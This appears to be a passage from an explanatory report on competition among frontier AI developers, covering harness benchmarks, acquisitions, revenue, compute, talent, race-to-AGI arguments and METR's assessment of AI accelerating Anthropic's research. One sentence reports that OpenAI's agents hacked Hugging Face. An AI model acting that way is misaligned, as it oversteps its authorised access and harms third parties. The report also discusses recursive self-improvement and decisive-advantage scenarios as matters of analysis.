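Two Claude models did much better in their maker's own harness, but neither of the newest flagship models did. On ShellBench, the pass rates of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were about ten percentage points lower in Claude Code than in OpenAI's Codex. Hermes, an independent harness, worked about as well as Codex for OpenAI's models and slightly better than Claude Code for Fable 5.2. A customer who wants to use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models therefore has a good reason to choose an independent harness.

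Owning the model brings commercial advantages that don't appear in these scores. A laboratory can prepare its harness for a model before release, set the price that competing framework makers pay, or refuse to supply them. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply cut the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company.

### SpaceX buys Cursor

Cursor became one of the most valuable AI startups without a frontier model of its own. Anysphere, a San Francisco company, launched the coding tool in 2023. Programmers could switch between models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX acquires AI unicorn Cursor in $60 billion deal*. Two of those suppliers, Anthropic and OpenAI, became Cursor's direct competitors when they launched Claude Code and Codex.

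Cursor was also developing its own models. In April 2026 it announced that it would train them on SpaceX's Colossus computing infrastructure, and said that a lack of compute had been limiting its progress, according to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026). Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) reported that the agreement gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work. In June SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor with its own shares, days after they began trading, according to Nusca's *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion* (2026).

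SpaceX's $60 billion acquisition of Cursor took effect on 14 August. Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) noted that Musk's AI business had won few corporate customers. Cursor already had them, and WTOP (2026) quoted SpaceX's description of Cursor's "distribution to expert software engineers" as a likely reason for the purchase. SpaceX needed more users for its model, and Cursor, which had users and a good harness, needed more of the chips that SpaceX had.

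On 30 November SpaceX gave Cursor the name of its existing coding tool, Grok Build. The older tool kept its appearance but now runs Cursor's software for coordinating agents, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). SpaceX replaced part of its own harness with one from a company that had never trained a leading model. Cursor's price is evidence that a harness and its users can be worth a great deal, but weaker evidence that a framework company can stay at the front on its own, because Cursor needed a much richer partner to train better models.

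Laboratories have also absorbed agent software in other ways. In July 2025, after OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf fell through, Google paid about $2.4 billion to license the startup's technology and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, and OpenClaw moved to a foundation.

### Making it easier to switch models

Frameworks also affect competition between laboratories by making it easier for customers to switch from one to another. A business that keeps its instructions, permissions and connections to other software in an independent framework can often change models without rebuilding its agent. On ShellBench, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5%, but Sol's estimated token cost was about a sixth of Astra's. Customers who can switch easily have little reason to pay for Astra on such tasks. They can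 also move to a rival's model within days of its release, which leaves the previous leader less time to profit from its lead.

SpaceX has kept this feature of Cursor. Grok Build's terminal tool supports models from Anthropic and Google, as well as some open-weight models. It can also import a user's settings from Claude Code and resume work begun in Claude Code or Codex, according to ITmedia's *SpaceX傘下のAIコーディングツール「Cursor」が「Grok Build」に刷新* (2026). These commands make it easier for customers to switch from Anthropic's and OpenAI's products to SpaceX's.

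Agent developers can offer a choice of models only as long as the suppliers allow it. OpenAI had planned to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, but announced that day that it would extend access temporarily. Engadget reported that OpenAI hadn't set a new end date.

Switching models can take more than changing a setting. According to Zhang and colleagues, LangChain found that a harness it had tuned for one model scored lower with another. A customer who moves an agent to a new model has to test the two together on the customer's own tasks, and may have to rewrite instructions that suited the old model.

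## Revenue, computing power, staff and national rivalry as reasons to hurry

Customers who can switch models within days reward whichever developer currently has the best one. A better model brings in revenue and investment, which the developer spends on compute to train the next model. Chips and skilled staff are scarce, so companies also compete to get them first. Some executives and officials also have non-commercial reasons to hurry, such as the belief that whoever builds AGI first will keep the advantage.

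### Revenue from the newest model

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. Anthropic told investors that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to a draft prospectus described in The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The 80% figure overstates a little how much revenue depends on new releases, because some of those customers would have kept paying for an older Claude.

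OpenAI's autumn is better evidence, since it included both a popular release and a disappointing one. Sales surged after GPT-6 came out in September. GPT-6.2 had a mixed reception, and OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook. People familiar with the matter put much of the blame on GPT-6.2, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

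Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a full year. Anthropic's was $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, Rai reported in *Anthropic IPO*. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* puts OpenAI's at about $68 billion for September when gross revenue from its partnerships is counted, which makes it easier to compare with Anthropic's. Anthropic's figure that month was $71 billion, so the gap between the two companies is smaller than it looks.

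In the spring of 2026, Benjamin Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of about eight-fold in early 2026. Much of the speed-up came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because its revenue was growing about ten-fold a year while OpenAI's was growing three- to four-fold.

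When revenue grows this fast, even a short lead is worth a lot. Suppose two companies' revenues follow the same path, but one is m months ahead, and revenue grows g-fold a year. On any given date,

leader's revenue / follower's revenue = g^(m/12)

If revenue grows eight-fold a year, a company two months ahead of a rival has about 41% more revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, or about 4.7-fold a year, and at that pace a two-month lead means 29% more revenue. If revenue is flat, as OpenAI's was this autumn, the lead adds nothing. The formula assumes that the follower reaches the same revenue two months later, so a follower that also loses customers to the leader will do worse than it predicts.

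At OpenAI, revenue and computing capacity have grown together. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025 while computing capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples*. More computing capacity can bring in more revenue, but a company with more customers also needs more chips to serve them.

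Anthropic can now pay for far more of its compute out of revenue. In the first half of 2025, it spent about two dollars on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue. A year later it spent 55 cents, The Indian Express reported in *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

### Old profits, new shares and debt

The incumbents can finance AI from businesses that were profitable long before it. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks capital spending, the money companies put into lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The table gives their plans for the whole year.

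| Company | Older sources of profit | Planned in January | Planned in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cloud services and retail | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | Advertising | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | Business software and cloud services | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | Advertising | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Much of this capacity goes to cloud customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so the totals don't show how much each incumbent spends on its own models.

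An incumbent can keep spending when its models are doing badly. In April, Mark Zuckerberg admitted to investors that Meta didn't have "a very precise plan" for how each of its AI products would develop, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. Meta's shares fell more than 6%, but it kept to its higher budget. Google could more easily justify its spending because it rents out its data centres and had cloud contracts worth more than $460 billion.

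Even these companies are running short of spare cash. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and capital spending, had shrunk to $1.2 billion a year by April, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at the four companies and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. By October, Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX had arranged a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

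Companies in the race have depended on outside investors from the start. Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, valuing the company at around $1.5 trillion, and trading began the next day. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) put the total raised at more than $107 billion, including $26 billion from a private sale of shares to investors such as Google and Microsoft. The listing was the largest in history, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June. OpenAI had also planned to go public in 2026, but Altman postponed the listing after the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

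Anthropic had plenty of cash when it listed. It had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still had about $132 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reported a tally of up to $807 billion in contracts for compute and other infrastructure, including some that Anthropic can cancel.

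Spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic's $807 billion of commitments come to about $81 billion a year, as much as its annualised revenue in October. If compute and infrastructure kept costing 55% of revenue, the company would need revenue of about $147 billion a year. Its customers have made no such long commitments, and many can leave at any time. Five of them provided about a quarter of its revenue. OpenAI's position is even tighter, with about $750 billion of computing commitments by the end of the decade.

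These contracts give a developer another reason to hurry, because it owes most of the money whether or not its next model sells.

Many investors doubt that the spending will pay for itself. The credit-rating company Moody's warned that the spending could "threaten credit quality" at six large companies, which had about $460 billion of direct debt, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. The International Monetary Fund worries that if AI falls short of expectations, share prices could fall just as debts become harder to repay and promised revenue doesn't come in. Google and Amazon could suffer several of these losses at once because they are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers.

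Falling prices add to the doubts. The price of processing text with AI has fallen 97% since the end of 2024, according to data from Morningstar, an investment research company. But Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst there, says even another 90% cut wouldn't reduce total spending if usage keeps growing as it has. Anthropic's results give some support to both sides, with an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

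Weak results can also make it harder to raise money. OpenAI is now raising less from private investors than it had planned, and at a lower valuation, $1.25 trillion. News of its missed revenue target contributed to a technology sell-off in early December, in which South Korea's main share index dropped 5.2%, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*. But OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it can keep spending for some time, and a weak model gives it more reason to release the next one. The doubts also hadn't reduced the incumbents' plans much by October. Microsoft cut its budget by $5 billion, but only because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

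### A limited supply of chips

More money speeds up a developer only if the developer can use it to buy or rent more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly six-fold in 2023. It also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about five-fold a year since 2020. If both trends continued, the largest training run's share of new chips would double each year, and developers would also need more chips to serve customers.

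The largest data centres are growing faster than chip sales. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. In September 2024, SpaceX's Colossus 1 had computing capacity equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. By the following June, a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, held the record with the equivalent of 300,000. New Carlisle later grew to about 700,000, at a capital cost of $35 billion.

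When computing power is scarce, companies benefit from ordering it early. A developer that expects to grow will reserve chips and electricity years ahead, which leaves less for its rivals, so they have to reserve earlier too. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic predicted that future demand for advanced AI would be limited "principally by the availability of compute". Todd found that the price of renting an H100 had risen 30% in four months, to around $2 an hour, after years of falling about 30% a year. Memory chips, fibre-optic cable and electric power were also in short supply in April.

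OpenAI and Anthropic have to rent computing power from companies that have much more of it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Bidding for chips probably does more to decide who leads than to speed up the whole field, at least until high prices pay for new factories and power stations, because OpenAI can't use a chip that Anthropic is renting. Owning chips doesn't guarantee a good model either. SpaceX owns Colossus 1, but Epoch now lists Anthropic as its user. Anthropic put the cost of its contracts with SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion in its prospectus, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Ordering early can also be a mistake if demand falls short or later models need less compute.

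### What people take with them

In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that Meta had made offers of that size for only a few leadership posts, and that the offers weren't simple signing bonuses. That summer The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had turned down an offer from Meta worth about $125 million over four years and then accepted one worth about $250 million.

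Such offers seem less strange when compared with the cost of compute, since $100 million covers roughly one day of Anthropic's rent to SpaceX. At a company that spends $20 billion a year on compute, a researcher who finds a way to use it 1% more efficiently saves $200 million a year. Few people can do this, and it's hard to know in advance who they are, so companies offer a lot to those with a record of success.

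Researchers who change jobs can save a new employer months because they remember which methods worked and which expensive experiments failed. They can't lawfully take a model's parameters or their old employer's secret code. California, where many of the leading developers are based, doesn't enforce most agreements not to join a competitor. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, from 2023, described Claude as very similar to OpenAI's GPT models and called this unsurprising because all seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI.

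A company that seems to be winning can offer more compute for experiments and shares that may rise in value. These attract good researchers, who help it stay ahead. But when researchers leave, their knowledge helps rivals catch up.

Meta's experience suggests that hiring alone isn't enough to take the lead. In September 2025, Weber and Renbarger wrote in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* that Meta was among the contenders, provided Zuckerberg could get his "expensive new hires" to work together. The hires may have helped Meta recover from Llama 4, but a year later its best models still trailed the leaders.

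### Whether the first to AGI would stay ahead

Some people think the first developer or country to build AGI could gain a permanent lead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument before rejecting it. The argument is that AGI could do most kinds of work, including research, so its owner's economy and technology would advance much faster than anyone else's, which would then bring military superiority. At the extreme, the owner would have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world.

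The argument for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it while rivals don't would give a decisive advantage, that it matters a great deal who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or likely to start. If all four assumptions are true, a country that holds back risks being dominated by one that races. AI systems that help with AI research could strengthen the case, because a small early lead might then grow.

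Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead in AI would be enough for one country to dominate another. If successive levels of AI capability were numbered, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. The leader would need to get far ahead, and rivals can prevent that by distilling its models or stealing their parameters. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level protects against the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. A state that feared permanent defeat might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

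The value of a lead depends on how much progress AI makes in that time. Followers now trail by roughly four to six months in general ability, which is a modest gap at today's pace. If AI came to do most AI research, however, six months might cover many levels of ability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the size of future leads as an open question. Their objection is therefore strong against the claim that any lead would be decisive, but weaker against the view that AI progress will speed up enormously.

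No commercial lead has lasted long so far, though being near the front brings in revenue. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there.

### Why a careful developer might want to lead

Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI partly over safety, reasoned that someone would build powerful AI whether or not they took part, and that researchers would need advanced models to learn how to make them safe. They also reasoned that leading would give a careful company influence. Big Technology's 2025 profile *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reported that Amodei hoped Anthropic's growing size would help him influence the industry's direction.

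The reasoning has some merit. It is hard to study how a highly capable model deceives people without having one, and governments and rivals pay more attention to a company that has frontier models.

It also added competitors by helping to bring about OpenAI and Anthropic, each of which competed with other companies for chips, staff and customers. Someone who expects AGI to arrive anyway may accept the added competition, but each group that acts on this expectation makes it more likely to come true.

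A careful company also has to earn enough to stay at the front. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with rivals that don't adopt similar ones. After reading the prospectus in October, Mowshowitz concluded that the company wouldn't slow down much on its own and that its core business plan was to have AI build better AI. But Anthropic also disclosed in the same filing that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and said the company would "not bend to either business nor political pressure".

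Anthropic's founders have kept the legal power to act on that promise. A special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most important matters, and the company warned investors that the founders might make decisions that reduce the value of the stock. This protects the founders from shareholders who want more speed, but they still have to pay suppliers and keep customers who can switch to a better model.

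### Staying ahead of China

Rivalry between governments adds to the pressure on companies. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Supporters of racing fear that an authoritarian government with the best AI could spread repression and make its power permanent. Altman and Amodei have argued that democracies need to develop AGI first.

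Companies can use the fear of falling behind China to ask for help or for fewer rules. OpenAI argued that restrictions on training with copyrighted material would harm the United States in its competition with China. Amodei has called for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. A company's commercial interest in an argument is a reason to check the premises more carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

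One premise of the argument from national rivalry is that China is racing to build AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't think a race between the US and China has really begun, and argue that neither country can be certain the other will race. The US could also provoke a race by acting as if one were already under way. If it announces a race and restricts China's access to chips, China has more reason to build its own chips and back its own developers. Those developers' progress then alarms the US further.

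Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that hurrying is dangerous even for a country sure of winning, because it would have less time to make its systems safe and a rival about to lose might attack first. Agreements to prevent such a war and laws against misuse also take time, which faster AI research can't provide. A country that slowed down alone would still be taking a risk if its rival were certain to continue, and they don't claim to have settled what it should do in that case.

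Governments also want control over AI, which can conflict with their aim of staying ahead of rival countries. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models without restriction. Amodei refused to let them be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had previously used only for foreign adversaries, although the company was one of the main reasons the United States was ahead.

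## AI systems that speed up AI research

In the year to October 2026, Anthropic improved its models about twice as fast as before, and most of the speed-up probably came from using AI in its own research. METR reached this conclusion in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after 11 weeks inside the company. A good model therefore earns its developer revenue and also helps build the next model. If this goes far enough, it becomes recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work. Anthropic hasn't reached that point, and people still direct its research.

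### From an idea to a better model

The history of Muon shows how an idea becomes part of a model. Muon is an optimizer, a rule that turns a model's prediction errors into changes to its parameters. Its inventors thought training would go faster if they reshaped each change so that a few directions didn't dominate it. They wrote the code, trained a small model with it and timed the training. Muon set a record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Chinese developers later used it in the much larger Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, according to METR (2026).

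Research at a frontier developer goes through the same steps of idea, code, experiment, analysis and full training run, but with more experiments. Some methods that help a small model don't help a large one, so researchers test promising methods at several sizes. The final run is so expensive that they want to be fairly sure a change will help before they include it.

Models now write much of the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, tracks how much code the company's engineers add per day. The amount was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures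 the quantity of code and not its quality.

Two items in METR's *Notes* help show how large the overstatement is. Thomas Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone make an Anthropic researcher more than twice as productive. But METR found that roughly half of the agent-written fixes that passed SWE-bench's tests weren't good enough for the software's maintainers to accept.

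Agents can also run experiments and compare the results. OpenAI says AI had meaningful input into the design of its latest models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. At Anthropic, though, staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers. METR concluded that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic researchers did describe "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon do so.

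### How a small lead could grow

Whether faster research leads to still faster research depends on how much each generation of models speeds up the work and how much harder the next generation is to build.

time for next generation = time for last generation × (growth in work needed / growth in research speed)

Suppose a firm takes six months to build a generation of AI models, and each new generation makes research 20% faster. If the work needed stays the same, the next generation takes five months, the one after that a little over four, and the seventh two. A rival that follows the same path two months behind starts a third of a generation behind. Two years later it is still two months behind, but that is now a whole generation. If each generation also takes 20% more work to build than the last, the pace stays at six months and the gap stays at a third of a generation. If it takes 30% more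 work, each generation takes longer than the last, even though the models keep getting better at research.

In this example, the leader gains capability but not time. It could also gain time if its models were much better research assistants than its rival's. Followers have so far limited such advantages by copying published methods and distilling the leaders' models, but they can't distil a model that its developer never sells. Anthropic decided to keep one model, which it calls Model 2, for internal use only, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Other developers are working on the same idea, and OpenAI wants to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028.

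### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up the company's research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

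Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. A private version, which METR read, was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

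METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on training, compute, staffing and AI use. They also saw benchmark scores for three models that Anthropic hadn't released. Anthropic finished training these models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

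The main public evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up comes from AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR, which also drew on evidence it couldn't publish, judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

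METR's result depends partly on unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that including internal models makes it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace hadn't otherwise changed than it is with public models alone.

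METR's choice of method matters more, with estimates of the speed-up ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. All the alternative analyses still showed a speed-up, but a speed-up of 1.1 would hardly matter.

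The index may also misjudge how useful a model is. It favours tasks with answers that a computer can verify, and Anthropic's models are running out of room to improve on many of its tests. Anthropic found Model 2 noticeably better than Claude Mythos 5 for internal work, but it scored only 1.5 points higher, or about a month of progress. METR lists problems that could bias the results in either direction, including the possibility that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow.

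METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. Anthropic used more compute each year, but it had also done so before the speed-up. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but they don't explain why it lasted. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old pace, as estimated, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times that pace without AI's help.

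The result surprised people who had followed the question. METR had thought a clear acceleration unlikely, because research gets harder over time and progress depends on growing compute. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers can't see some key intermediate measures, the estimates of algorithmic progress, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. They can examine the 1.9 figure and the objections to it, but they largely have to trust METR on the claim that AI caused most of the speed-up. METR says readers have to trust it far more than is ideal, and that both its staff and Anthropic's are very unsure how to fit the evidence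 together.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Both reasons are credible and come from the competition. If a method really doubles the pace of research, telling rivals about it would erase Anthropic's advantage and speed up the whole field.

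Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR's dependence on companies for access is a more lasting problem. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could make companies less willing to give it access again. It still criticised the redactions and said that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

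McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks. On 9 November, four days after METR published, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably didn't meet the threshold by itself. The next day, it stated in an amendment to its prospectus that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

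### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling the work

Anthropic's staff think AI helps them far more than METR's figure might suggest. In informal internal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what people had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

Cotra explains how a large gain for researchers could produce only a doubling for the company. A model's capability depends on how much compute went into training and how efficiently the training used it. Better algorithms improve the efficiency, and the growth rates add up:

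capability growth = growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency

Suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency each contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If compute still contributes one, algorithmic efficiency must contribute three for the total to reach four, so algorithmic progress must triple for overall progress to double. Cotra thinks the realistic figure is about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

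Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic formula in which labour and experiment compute matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

If compute for experiments gets no extra boost, doubling the rate of research takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra raises the figure for tripling to roughly ten times. This is like giving each researcher ten working days per calendar day, rather than nine extra colleagues, who would have to coordinate with one another.

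Cotra finds the match with the staff's figure surprisingly good, but it is weak confirmation. If labour counted for a third instead of a half in the formula, tripling the rate would take 27 times as much labour. METR considered the Slack polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In May, METR (2026) had made similar objections to Anthropic's survey evidence, criticising the sample size and the framing of the questions. The index scores are better evidence than the polls or the formula.

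### OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November OpenAI published a different measure of progress, the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use it to compare models and set common safety standards. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Loss measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code:

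loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

A lower loss means better predictions. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (in natural logarithms), meaning it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, or 40%. An internal model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, began solving long-standing mathematical problems one after another. Small drops in loss can therefore accompany large gains in ability, though nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which loss.

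*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports measurements by METR's staff showing that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old pace but takes less than five months at the new one. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, would have suggested a slowdown.

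The factor of seven is due in large part to how little pretraining loss had improved before. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2's loss was hardly better than GPT-4's after almost three years. Yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable, because OpenAI's progress had come from reinforcement learning and reasoning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. The set of test code is also small, and the researcher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, which might have affected the comparison.

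OpenAI attributes the 2026 drop mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. Its record is therefore good evidence that pretraining has sped up at a second leading developer, but much weaker evidence about whether AI was the cause.

### What agents have managed by themselves

The NanoGPT speedrun allows a more direct comparison of people and agents. Contestants start from a model with 124 million parameters and try to reach a set loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. With help from Claude Code, a METR researcher classified each record by how original its idea was.

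Only four records credited an AI agent, each alongside a person. One agent combined several calculations into a single faster routine, and another improved how the chip reads its memory. A third found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the program's settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions shallow or moderate. None was nearly as significant as Muon, the contest's one early invention.

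These results are weaker evidence against automated research than they first appear. METR found that the four records looked much like a random sample of recent human ones, so they can't establish that agents have shallower ideas. Shallow and moderate changes together also produced a 21-fold speed-up, which deeper ideas multiplied by only about 1.5, so an agent that never had a deep idea could still have been very useful. But the records include only successes, and nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts failed, how much compute the agents used or how much a person guided them. The study also ended in April 2026, before Anthropic trained the internal models behind much of METR's later result.

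Hong's November trial at Epoch is more recent and harder to explain away. No model reached the standard for employees, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

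Epoch doesn't train frontier models, so its tasks differ from Anthropic's. But both results fit a division of labour in which AI can save researchers days of work by doing much of the coding and routine testing, while people still decide what is worth doing.

### Whether bottlenecks will stop the loop

Compute for experiments is the most obvious limit. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments to finish, and AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the project goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast researchers could only double its speed. Under Cotra's formula, which has no such ceiling, ten times the labour makes algorithmic progress about 3.2 times as fast. The two calculations differ in whether they let extra thought substitute for compute, for example when researchers choose better experiments or stop bad ones early.

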